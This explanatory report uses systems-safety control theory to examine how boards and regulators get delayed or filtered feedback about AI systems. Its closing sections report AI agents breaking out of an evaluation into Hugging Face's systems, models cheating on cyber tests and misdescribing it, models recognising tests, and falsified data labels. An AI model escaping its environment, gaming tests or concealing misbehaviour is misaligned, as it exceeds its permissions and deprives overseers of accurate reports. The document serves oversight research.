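# Missing and delayed feedback from AI systems to company boards and regulators

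## How overseers depend on feedback

An overseer is any body with authority over a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or over its products. A board of directors can refuse a product launch or dismiss the chief executive, a regulator can order a recall, a court can award damages, and a legislature can change the rules for everyone. Overseers almost never watch an AI system at work. The directors of a chatbot company do not read the chatbot's daily conversations, and a vehicle regulator does not observe each car on the road. They learn what a system does through feedback channels, which include test results, complaints, research memos, incident reports, audits and, occasionally, an employee who has given up on management.

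Five overseers recur in the AI case:

- Company boards supervise executives on behalf of the owners and, at some AI companies, of a stated public mission.
- California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, receives the safety incident reports that a 2025 state law requires from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.
- The EU AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act.
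- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States, automated driving included.
- The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices manufacturers may sell, among them devices that run on AI.

### The control loop

Boards and regulators are part of what engineers call a control loop. A household thermostat is one of the simplest examples. The thermostat is the controller and the room is the controlled process. A sensor measures the temperature, and if the reading falls below the target, the thermostat takes a control action by switching on the heating. The next reading is the feedback. The thermostat also has a small process model that represents the room. It contains the present temperature, the target, and perhaps a rule about how rooms warm. The thermostat responds only to the temperature stored in this model.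 If the sensor is next to a radiator, the heating will go off while the house is still cold, even though every component is working as intended.

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson lists four conditions that any controller, human or automatic, must meet. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the state of the system, contain a model of the system, and be able to find out what state the system is in. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson calls these the goal, action, model and observability conditions. She takes them from W. Ross Ashby, who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

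One of her examples shows how little it helps to meet only three of the conditions. In 1987 the captain of the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring believing that the doors to the car deck were shut. They were open, and the ship capsized. The captain wanted a safe crossing, had the authority to stay in port, and presumably understood the danger of sailing with the doors open, but he had no reliable way to tell whether they were shut.

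A board of directors can have a goal and considerable power while depending on executives' briefings for its picture of the company's AI system. Among public agencies, one office may receive information while another has the power to act on it. Cal OES, for example, receives incident reports, but the state's attorney general has the power to sue a developer over a violation, so information has to pass between the two offices.

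Process models exist at every level of an organisation. In Leveson's example, the manager of an oil refinery needs to know how well crews maintain the safety equipment, how well staff are trained and whether they follow the safety rules. The chief executive of the parent company has a much less detailed picture of any one refinery but needs a broader picture of all of them. Information has to lose detail as it moves up, since nobody at the top could use all of it, and the hard part is choosing which details to leave out.

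### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson built an accident model on this loop, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). She meant it to replace the habit of explaining an accident as a chain of events leading back to a "root cause". Leveson objects that the investigator chooses where the chain begins. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, a worker left out a metal disk while washing pipes, and the worst industrial accident in history followed. An investigator could call that omission the root cause, but the company had already shut off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff, and a similar leak the year before had not ended in catastrophe. Leveson thinks something else would have set off the disaster if the disk had been in place.

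The basic unit in STAMP is a constraint, a limit on the system's behaviour. Leveson's recurring example is a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled both the catalyst and the cooling water. The constraint was that water must flow whenever catalyst does. The software could break that constraint by opening the valves in the wrong order, even if no part failed. Under STAMP, an accident happens when a system's controls do not adequately enforce its constraints, and the investigator asks why they did not.

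Safety is a property of a whole system in its setting. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but can't judge its safety without knowing which plant it sits in. Leveson's example is a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping mall, but not equally safe. Much the same argument applies to AI models. A laboratory test can establish how often a model gives a certain kind of answer, but the product's safety also depends on who uses it, for how long and with what other software attached. An overseer therefore needs reports from use as well as from testing.

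Leveson describes a hierarchy, called the control structure, that enforces the constraints. Legislatures are at the top, followed by regulatory agencies, courts, insurers, unions and industry associations, then company management, then project and operations managers, and finally the people and computers that run the physical process. Each level sends constraints to the level below, in the form of laws, standards, company policies or work instructions, and receives measurements of how well those constraints are holding. Leveson draws the hierarchy once for developing a system and once for operating it, because the firm that designs an aircraft and the airline that flies it answer to different supervisors and need information from each other.

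Her diagram already contains most of the feedback channels that matter for AI. Legislatures learn from government reports, hearings, lobbying and accidents. Agencies receive accident and incident reports, change notices and whistleblower testimony. Company management gets status reports, risk assessments and incident reports, and audit reports pass upward within the operating company. She published the diagram in 2004, two decades before any law required a frontier developer to report an incident.

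Leveson writes that safety does not require government regulation, provided that someone suitable holds each responsibility in the hierarchy. She prefers that company management hold these responsibilities because it controls the design directly. Government has to step in where companies cannot or will not fulfill them. She adds that courts tend to take over where no regulator has authority.

Most of the support for STAMP comes from accidents that Leveson and others re-analysed with it afterwards. This shows that STAMP can organise an account of an accident, but it is weaker evidence that STAMP can prevent one. The better evidence concerns STPA, the hazard analysis method that Leveson built on STAMP. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a comparison in which two expert teams analysed the same system at a fertilizer plant. The first team used HAZOP, the process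 industry's standard method, before the system went into operation. It produced 436 recommended actions but missed a valve requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The second team applied STPA after the fire, without knowing about it and using only design information from before the system started up. Leveson counts the study in STPA's favour, but she invented the method and concedes that scientific comparisons are only beginning. These limits do not undermine the more modest use of STAMP as a vocabulary for asking who knows what and who told them.

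### The valve indicator at Three Mile Island

The safety researcher Richard Cook, whose argument Leveson adopts, observed that people who ran mechanical equipment got feedback just by standing next to it and feeling its heat and vibration. In a train's cab, even the flicker of a gauge needle showed that the engine valves were moving and that the gauge was still connected. Once electrical controls let operators move away from the equipment, designers had to decide in advance what operators would need to see, and they were likely to have provided no display for a situation they had not foreseen.

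On 28 March 1979, misleading feedback contributed to an accident in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a relief valve opened correctly when pressure in the cooling system rose, but failed to close when the pressure fell. Reactor coolant escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut and did not heed other signs that it was open. Worried that the system was filling with water, they cut the emergency injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, despite the open valve, if they had left the injection alone.

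The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the control room got the indicator light after the same valve stuck open a year before the accident. The plant had recognised that operators lacked feedback about the valve, but the light showed only the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. Later accounts blur this distinction. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, writes that instruments indicated a closed valve, and Leveson describes operators ordering a valve to open, when the command was to close. This report follows the Commission's version.

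Overseers often receive two kinds of evidence together. Evidence of procedure shows that somebody issued an instruction or completed a required step, while evidence of state shows what the system is actually doing. If an AI developer tells its board that staff ran every test in the company's safety policy, that is evidence of procedure. The rate at which the model helped testers with forbidden requests is evidence of state. Evidence of procedure is useful because a skipped step is itself a warning, but it doesn't show what the system is doing, just as the light didn't show the position of the valve.

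Regulators make the same mistake as operators. When a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014, Dutch authorities had been inspecting the site every year. According to Leveson, the inspectors checked that the company had the right documented procedures and made a few spot checks on whether staff followed them. They either did not notice or did not react when Shell departed from its own safety management system. Checking paperwork would also not easily have revealed a change in the catalyst. Tests had once shown that the catalyst did not react with the liquid used to warm the reactor. Its composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests, and everyone still believed that a runaway reaction was impossible. Developers update AI models far more often than Shell changed its catalyst, and test results for one version may not hold for the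 next.

The Dutch government had adopted a lighter style of supervision that left companies to identify their own shortcomings, at least partly because it lacked resources. Leveson describes a wider move from "oversight" to "insight", in which the upper level sets objectives and the lower level works out how to meet them. She does not condemn this move, but she notes that accident reports on a lost Milstar satellite and two lost Mars probes all cite a poor transition to insight as a factor. Laws that let AI developers write their own safety frameworks and then require developers to follow them take a similar approach. They can work, but only if overseers receive information besides the frameworks themselves.

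### Six channels from AI systems to overseers

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, people at both the manufacturer and the regulator had noticed the problem, but their warnings did not reach the utilities. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants of the same make, and that the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, did not inform its customers. One of its senior engineers had warned 13 months earlier that operators needed more precise instructions, a warning that might have prevented the accident. An official of the regulator had raised the likelihood of such operator errors in January 1978, but the regulator did not notify the utilities either.

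For any channel, the person who notices something may not be the one who passes it on. The table lists both roles for the six channels through which overseers learn most of what they know about AI systems. It describes the usual arrangement, but individual companies and laws differ.

| Channel | Who senses | Who transmits | Who receives | Decision it should inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations (structured tests of a model) | The developer's test teams; outside testers with access from the developer | The developer, often in a system card, its published account of tests and safeguards | Boards, the EU AI Office, the public | Whether to release a model, and with which safeguards |
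| Tester and user warnings | Testers before release; users and their families afterwards | The developer's product and support staff; sometimes the user directly | Product managers first; boards and regulators if someone escalates | Whether to delay, change or withdraw a product |
| Internal research | The company's own researchers | Research managers, executives and lawyers | Executives and boards; courts and legislatures if documents come out | Whether to redesign a product or warn its users |
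| Employee disclosures | Staff with first-hand knowledge | The employee, past management | Boards, regulators, legislators, journalists | Whether to investigate, and how far to trust official reports |
| Incident reports | The developer's or manufacturer's monitoring staff; the people harmed | The developer or manufacturer, usually under a legal duty | Cal OES, the EU AI Office, NHTSA, the FDA | Whether to order a recall, restrict use or change a rule |
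| Audits | An outside auditor, within the access that the company grants | The auditor, often by way of the company that pays | Boards and, in some regimes, regulators | Whether the developer's own claims deserve reliance |

The developer appears in the third column of nearly every row, so the party being overseen also controls the feedback its overseers receive. It can select, reword or withhold information, which leaves overseers with filtered feedback. Overseers have a fair reason to rely on the developer, because it has the logs, staff and technical knowledge, and without its information they would know almost nothing. But filtering is hard for them to detect, since a report that omits problems looks the same as one from a period with few problems. Employee disclosures avoid this filtering, but they depend on one person's willingness to risk a career.

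Filtering adds to the faults that any feedback channel can have. Leveson classifies these as a missing channel, lost messages, delay, and a sensor that gives a wrong reading or none. Delay affects each kind of feedback differently. Evaluations, testers' warnings and internal research can reach an overseer before a release is decided, whereas incident reports describe a system already in use.

Incident reporting has the same difficulty that Cook described in control rooms. Whoever writes the rule must decide in advance which events count, such as a death, a crash above a certain severity, or a model escaping its test environment. Developers then build their monitoring around that definition. A kind of event that the drafters did not imagine may harm people for some time without anyone having a duty to report it, much as a stuck valve can drain a reactor unnoticed when the indicator light is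 not connected to the valve.

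## What absent, filtered and late reports do to decisions

The operators at Three Mile Island cut the water supply to a reactor that was losing coolant, a decision that made sense given what they believed about the plant. Boards and regulators can make the same kind of mistake. In STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, such a decision is an unsafe control action, meaning one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. A controller can commit one by acting when it should not, failing to act, acting too early or too late, or stopping at the wrong moment.

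An example for an AI company is "the board approves a release while a severe hazard is unresolved". Approval is harmless in most contexts, and only the clause beginning with "while" makes it unsafe. In the STPA Handbook, the method's manual, Leveson and Thomas (2018) tell analysts to work backwards from such a sentence. The analyst first asks what belief would make the action look reasonable. Here the directors presumably believe that no severe hazard exists, or that staff have dealt with it. The analyst then has to explain how they came to believe this while the hazard was there. Leveson and Thomas give four possible causes of a wrong process model:

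- The controller receives incorrect feedback.
- The controller receives correct feedback but misinterprets or ignores it.
- The feedback arrives late or never.
- The necessary feedback does not exist.

The finished explanation is a loss scenario. Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake is listing single faults, such as "report delayed", which hides how several ordinary circumstances combine.

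### Four loss scenarios for one release

Incorrect feedback destroyed NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) describes how it happened. The lander's legs unfolded during the descent, as planned, and the movement shook the sensors in the footpads. The software treated the sensors' brief signal as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines while the probe was still about 40 metres up. It hit the surface at 50 miles an hour. The shaking was within the sensors' design limits, and the computer did what its programmers had specified.

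The same thing can happen on the way to a board. A test team checks a model for a severe hazard and finds none. Developers then change the model, and an assistant preparing the directors' briefing puts the old result under the new model's name. The directors conclude that the hazard is absent and approve the release. Leveson and Thomas add that an accurate reading can still mislead. When an aircraft's wheels lock, a wheel-speed sensor correctly reads zero while the aircraft is still sliding. Similarly, a low number of complaints may be accurate but misleading if users do not know where to complain.

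In the scenario for misread or ignored feedback, the hazard appears on page 70 of the briefing, under the heading "residual risks". Either the directors take the phrase to mean small risks, or they understand it but nobody wants to raise the hazard because the company has already announced the launch date.

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people in 2005. Leveson writes that company audits and assessments had found serious risks but no intervention followed, and that managers ignored smaller incidents that should have warned them. She blames complacency and a preference for short-term profit over process safety. Managers also discouraged staff from reporting safety problems upward, so those who had the audits were probably missing other information. Her summary is short and written with hindsight, and it does not show how many other serious findings managers did act on.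 Still, a shortage of information does not seem to have been the main problem, since managers were already disregarding good audits and would have disregarded another.

An analyst could also classify Texas City differently. Leveson and Thomas list a wrong process model as only one reason for an unsafe control action. Another is an inadequate control algorithm, which for human controllers means a poor way of making decisions. A manager who reads an audit, believes it and decides that the repairs can wait understands the situation but has a bad decision rule. More feedback helps a manager who did not understand the audit, but one with a bad rule needs different incentives or a superior who can overrule the decision. Leveson and Thomas also mention controllers who assume that an earlier order has been carried out. A board that demands a fix in March and approves the release in April, without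 asking whether anyone made the fix, is making the same assumption as the operators who trusted the valve light.

As an example of late feedback, suppose testers find the hazard nine days before the board votes. Their report goes to a product manager, who wants to confirm the finding and forwards it ten days later. At the meeting the chair asks for objections and hears none. Leveson and Thomas warn particularly about controllers that substitute a default value when no feedback arrives. Here the board assumes by default that there is no hazard if none is reported. The release goes wrong because the report is late and the board relies on this default. Little damage would result if reports always came on time or if the board refused to vote without one.

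Finally, the feedback may not exist. If a hazard develops over weeks of use, but the company tests only single conversations and doesn't count the relevant complaints, no report of it can reach the board, however honest and quick everyone is.

A Dutch city may be missing systematic errors in Avola, a tool that helps its caseworkers judge who is eligible for welfare benefits. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to the tool. The city's impact assessment stated that nobody tracked error metrics, and that errors did happen but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Complaints go back to the caseworker who handled the case, and the researchers think it possible that nobody adds them up. If so, a systematic error would look like a handful of unrelated ones, and nobody would ask the contractor to correct it. The aldermen,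 who decide whether the city adopts such tools, rely on the risk assessments that staff report to them. This scenario is possible, but the study did not establish that harm had occurred. The researchers worked with only eight participants, found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment, and acknowledge that the contractor may test the tool more rigorously than the city's paperwork suggests.

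### Silence as evidence

Most of the time an overseer hears nothing and has to decide how much to infer from that. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an overseer initially thinks there is a 10% chance, *p*, that a product has a severe hazard. Let *r* be the chance that a report would have reached the overseer by now if the hazard were real, and assume for now that nobody sends false reports.

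Silence can come about in two ways. Either there is no hazard, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, or there is a hazard and no report got through, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *r*). Together these come to 1 − *pr*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

chance of a hazard after silence = *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

If an overseer initially puts the risk of a hazard at 10% and a real hazard would be reported 90% of the time, silence lowers the estimate to 0.01 / 0.91, or 1.1%. If a real hazard would be reported only 20% of the time, silence lowers the estimate only to 0.08 / 0.98, or 8.2%. A board that starts from the same 10% and accepts a risk of at most 2% would need a channel that reports about 82% of real hazards before it could rely on silence alone.

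The reporting rate, *r*, can fall to 20% without a cover-up. If testers notice four hazards in five, a manager forwards half of those, and the executive who writes the board's briefing includes half of what the manager forwards, *r* is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. The manager and the executive may each have sensible reasons for what they leave out.

If the overseer assumes that 90% of hazards are reported when the true figure is 20%, it believes that a product with no report has a 1.1% risk of a hazard. The actual risk is 8.2%, more than seven times as high. Among 1,000 similar products, 100 have a hazard, and the overseer hears about roughly 20 of them. It should have expected 90 reports, so the low count should reveal the mistake, but only if the overseer is sure of its original 10% estimate. If it isn't, it may conclude that hazards are rare, because at a 90% reporting rate, 20 reports imply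 about 22 hazards in all, with two unreported. An industry with few hazards and one with poor reporting can therefore produce the same count, and the overseer needs another source of information to tell them apart.

Real channels also carry false reports, which hardly change the result while they are rare. But if harmless products set off reports as often as dangerous ones do, neither a report nor the lack of one helps the overseer judge whether a product is dangerous.

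In the formula, *r* is the chance that a report would have arrived by now, so it depends on the date. A channel that eventually reports 90% of hazards may have reported almost none of them two weeks after the first tests. A board that votes then should keep its estimate close to the original 10%.

### The time budget

Five things have to happen before feedback can change an outcome. Someone detects the problem, someone passes it on, the overseer reads it, the overseer decides, and someone carries out the decision. The times add up, and the total has to fit into whatever time is available:

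detect + pass on + read + decide + act < time until the harm or the next release, whichever comes first

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that detection takes 10 days, passing on the report takes 15, reading it takes 7, waiting for the committee's next meeting takes 21 and carrying out the committee's order takes 5, for a total of 58 days. If the developer releases a new version every 42 days, the order takes effect 16 days after the version it concerns has been replaced. A law that requires the developer to pass on reports within one day cuts the total to 44 days, which is still two days too long. If the committee instead agrees in advance what it will do about a given kind of report, and so decides in 2 days rather than 21, the total falls from 58 days to 39 and the order arrives in time. Lawmakers can write reporting deadlines into a statute more easily than they can any other part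 of the loop, but these deadlines shorten only one of the five steps.

The first term, detection, can hide a long delay, because people may notice a signal well before they understand it. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. The paper proposes that developers publish how long each new generation of a system took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review that the team had defined beforehand.

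The two durations need not match. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the point where they are equal is not a natural threshold, and that a long review can still be a bad one. They worry about "review debt", meaning that a company trains or releases the next generation before anyone has properly assessed the open problems of the last. Review debt amounts to repeatedly exceeding the time budget from one release to the next. When harms follow a release within hours, no board or agency could complete the loop in time, so whatever control it has must come before the release.

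### Missing owners in published safety frameworks

The numbers above are invented, partly because nobody outside the companies has the real ones. But outsiders can still check whether the companies' public documents describe a complete loop. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* for a generic frontier developer that uses its own AI agents internally. They combined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with system cards, risk reports and the relevant laws into one description of how such a company says it governs itself. For each control loop in that description, they asked who acts, on what, and with what feedback.

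The exercise produced about 50 completeness and consistency items. Public documents were fairly detailed about day-to-day technical controls but said much less about who sets policy and who coordinates. Carlucci and colleagues found no named executor for four control actions: maintaining the policy on what an AI model may access; assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires; pausing or restricting a model; and reporting incidents. The table shows the entries most relevant to an overseer.

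| Decision or duty | Who carries it out, according to the public documents | What feedback that person receives |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how far to scale up a model's capability, training or use | The executive responsible for safety | None specified |
| Allow temporary internal use before a full audit is complete | The executive responsible for safety | None specified |
| Pause, restrict or reroute a model after confidence in it drops | Nobody named | None specified |
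| Report a safety incident to the regulator | Nobody named | The incident itself, in unspecified detail |

The second and third rows show an imbalance that the researchers also point out. A named person may widen the use of a model before the checks are finished, but the documents do not name anyone who may narrow it afterwards. A regulator that receives no incident reports has no public way to find out who was supposed to send them, and it has little basis for estimating *r* in the calculation above.

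Carlucci and colleagues then used STPA to look for unsafe control actions, such as a safety team shutting down an AI agent only after it has produced harmful output. They give two explanations. In "feedback missing or delayed", the signal exists at its source but gets held up, queued or lost on the way. In "procedural delay", the controller knows what to do, but the organisation's decision process takes too long. They also list as a hazard a system that works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and step in, which is another way of describing the time budget. These scenarios concern a stop command inside a company, where the delay may be minutes. Applying them to a board that meets every few weeks is an extrapolation, though presumably a safe one, because delay causes more trouble for a slower controller.

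Carlucci and colleagues relied on public documents and do not claim that the missing owners are missing in practice, since a company may have assigned the job without saying so. The study also merges several companies into one generic developer, which could hide an owner that one of them names. The researchers accept that other analysts would have drawn a different control structure from the same sources. They used large language models to help read the material, to draft around 250 loss scenarios and to sort these into some 30 types, and they describe the results as candidates. They decline to rank the hazards by likelihood because the operating data needed are not public. The study is therefore good evidence about what an outsider can verify but weak evidence about how well any particular company runs.

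### Delegation to the developer

When a feedback loop is slow, Leveson recommends giving more responsibility to the lower levels, which get information sooner. This is usually sensible. A pilot deals with an engine alarm because the aviation regulator cannot, and a refinery operator must be free to stop a reaction without calling head office. For AI systems, the level nearest the process is the developer, which can change a model the same day.

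The problem is that the developer then measures the hazard, judges whether the measurement matters, chooses whether to release, and reports on all of this to an overseer. It also loses money if it decides against release. Delegation can work if the overseer keeps an independent view of how the party below it uses its freedom, which the inspectors at Moerdijk largely lacked. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where the American regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft and two crashes killed 346 people. They give the case only one line, and several other things went wrong with that aircraft, but it shows that a regulator can keep its formal authority while losing most of its independent knowledge.

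Texas City makes the problem look worse, because the company's own auditors found the risks and the same company decided what to do about them. If an AI developer can find a hazard, weigh it against a launch date and go ahead without any outsider knowing it made that decision, its overseers will learn of the hazard when it causes harm.

### Independent sensors and decisions that wait

An overseer that wants to use STAMP needs two things. The first is a source of feedback that does not pass through the party it oversees. In the silence calculation, the chance of a hazard after silence was 8.2% with the weak 20% channel. A second channel that would catch half of all hazards independently of the first can lower the chance to 4.3% when both are silent. If the second channel also runs through the manager who loses most of the first channel's reports, the improvement may disappear. Independence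 depends partly on money and employment. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks the software that astronauts' lives depend on. They ask for the same independence in anyone who supervises an AI laboratory, and suggest finding out who can dismiss the supervisor.

The other requirement is that a release decision should wait for the feedback it depends on, so the overseer has to stop treating a missing report as a good one. Before each vote, a board could demand a signed statement that a named team looked for a given hazard and what it found, and block the release if the statement is missing. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to go further and publish, in advance, what must be complete before the next major step may begin. They admit that such a rule only moves discretion to whoever defines "complete", and a company can define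 it narrowly. Waiting may also delay a useful product, and a company that waits alone may lose ground to others. *Who Can Say No?* is a proposal, and it acknowledges that none of the theory it draws on proves that its measures would work.

A sceptic could object that agencies and boards are not thermostats, and STAMP's defenders can only partly answer this. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses the method because it treats organisations and machines together as control structures, but claims only that "many" such systems can be modelled this way. The paper also says that its own framework does not yet cover systems with no single controller. AI oversight looks rather like such a system, since a disaster agency, an attorney general, a European office and several boards each handle part of it.

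In the Dutch study, this objection came from staff of the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city. They contributed less to the system map than the other participants. One said that their work was about "the human interest" and that mapping systems was a completely different way of thinking. A colleague remarked that the only human connection on the map was between the citizen and the caseworker. This is a fair complaint about what such diagrams leave out, but de Troya and colleagues still used the ombudsman staff's questions to find gaps in the city's information.

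Executives, unlike a thermostat's sensor, have a stake in what they report. Economists study this problem through principal–agent theory, which deals with people who act on behalf of others but have more information and different goals. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the theory to every link in the chain, from society to governments, from governments to laboratories and from boards to executives. Sociologists add that organisations often adopt a procedure because it looks proper and then carry on as before. STAMP can represent both patterns, as bad feedback or a bad decision rule, but it does not predict which executive will withhold information, or when.

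An overseer's responses to reports affect what it hears later, and the thermostat model leaves this out. The calculation treated *r* as a fixed property of the channel. That would be right for a thermometer, since a room doesn't get warmer because someone is about to check it, but people who report to an overseer react to what it does with their reports. A manager who saw a colleague lose a promotion over bad news will forward less of it, and *r* falls without any change in the formal procedure. A regulator that fines companies for every incident they report, and has no other way of finding incidents, gives them a reason to report fewer.

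## Safety evaluations and when their results arrive

In a safety evaluation, testers give a model a task, such as attacking a simulated network, repeat the test many times and count how often the model does something dangerous. The developer interprets the count, decides whether to release the model and publishes some of the results in a system card. At any of these steps, a warning can fail to reach an overseer.

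### How long testers get

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week before the launch that May, and that employees had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times's sources said that staff and outside testers now had days to examine new models, whereas GPT-4's testers had had six months. Some also objected that OpenAI tested earlier versions of a model, called checkpoints, instead of the one it released. OpenAI answered that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were practically identical to the released models. The same difficulty arises whenever a developer changes a model after release, as OpenAI did in April 2025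 with a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users.

Both newspapers relied largely on anonymous sources, and neither showed that a hurried test had missed a particular hazard. A 2025 test provides better evidence of what extra time can reveal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI systems, looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought that an attacker could not use them. After further analysis, it combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. If testing had ended after the first analysis, the team would have reported both vulnerabilities as harmless.

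By 2026 testers still had little time, but OpenAI had begun to disclose this. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could not complete its tests of how well monitors catch misbehaviour by the model when it works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. Automation helps testers do more in a short time, and Apollo ran one simulated task 30,000 times, including control runs. But people still have to design the tests and read the surprising transcripts, and Apollo cited the short window as one reason not to read much into the low rates of misbehaviour it found.

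### Internal use and late system cards

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Until then, the public could use the model without seeing its safety results. Google's position was that it documents a model fully once the experimental stage is over.

A card published on time can still be incomplete or wrong. OpenAI published Astra's card on 3 September 2026, the day the rollout began. On 9 September it expanded the section on alignment, which concerns how reliably a model does what people intend, to stress that not observing failures does not establish reliability. On 22 September it corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test. OpenAI lists these changes at the top of the card, which is good practice, but anyone who relied on the first edition had the wrong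 health scores for 19 days.

Employees usually get a model before the public does, and testing is a form of use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI then required Astra to pass new alignment tests before employees could use it as a coding agent, restricted its use for a period after that, and paused any work with the model that did not meet the new safeguards. OpenAI now considers safeguards against harmful cyber actions necessary during development as well as at release. Outsiders read about the internal checks in the system card, after employees had been using the model for a while.

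This gap matters more as models get better at AI research. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, roughly the ability to speed up the development of further AI. A model with that ability has much of its effect inside the company, and outsiders can't read its system card until release day.

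### Who picks the tests and sets the bar

OpenAI's agreements with CAISI and AISI are voluntary, so the company largely determines what these evaluators can see. Limits on access affect evaluators' results. Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of an older model, GPT-5.5. AISI found that on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it expected from OpenAI's interface were missing. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, who might get fuller access.

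The developer also decides what result would stop a release. Safety frameworks should settle this in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Most companies made almost no commitment to look for risks not yet identified, and all twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. The frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who could veto a decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

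The grades deserve some caution because the benchmark follows an earlier proposal by some of the same people at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, and because the researchers graded written commitments, which may be better or worse than a company's actual practice. An industry only a few years old will also look poor beside nuclear power, so it is more informative to compare AI companies with what their peers have already agreed to do. A company that adopted the best practice of any of its peers on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Some companies had also weakened their commitments over time without explaining why, so a board that approved a framework one year could be relying on a weaker version the next.

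A framework matters most when a result is ambiguous, as many are. On a test of the practical knowledge needed to create biological threats, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% expert level that OpenAI uses as a warning mark. But the model had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation and treats Astra as "High" risk in biology and chemistry. A developer under more pressure to launch could have quoted the lower figure without saying anything false.

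### When models cheat or recognise the test

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, faced a harder scoring problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for Sol was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. Counting cheating as failure lowers the estimate, and counting it as success raises it. I don't think either choice is plainly right, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task but may have shown a skill that should worry an overseer more.

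AISI has found that every frontier model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat. According to The Decoder, asking the models about the cheating did not reliably reveal it, since they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half the cases. AISI's counts are lower bounds, because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that signs of such recognition in a model's written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. A year later, Apollo found them in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. The tests differed, so the two sets of figures do not form a single trend.

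How much this distorts a result depends on whether the model writes its suspicion down. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Suppose that it behaved honestly whenever it suspected a test. If it suspected one in half the runs, the rate in the other half would be 0.34%, still far below the 36% that Apollo measured for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if it suspected one in 95% of runs, mostly without writing it down, the rate in the remaining 5% would be 3.4%, twenty times the reported rate. In a separate comparison of the two models, OpenAI set aside the runs with written suspicion, and Astra kept its advantage. Testers can't do the same for suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

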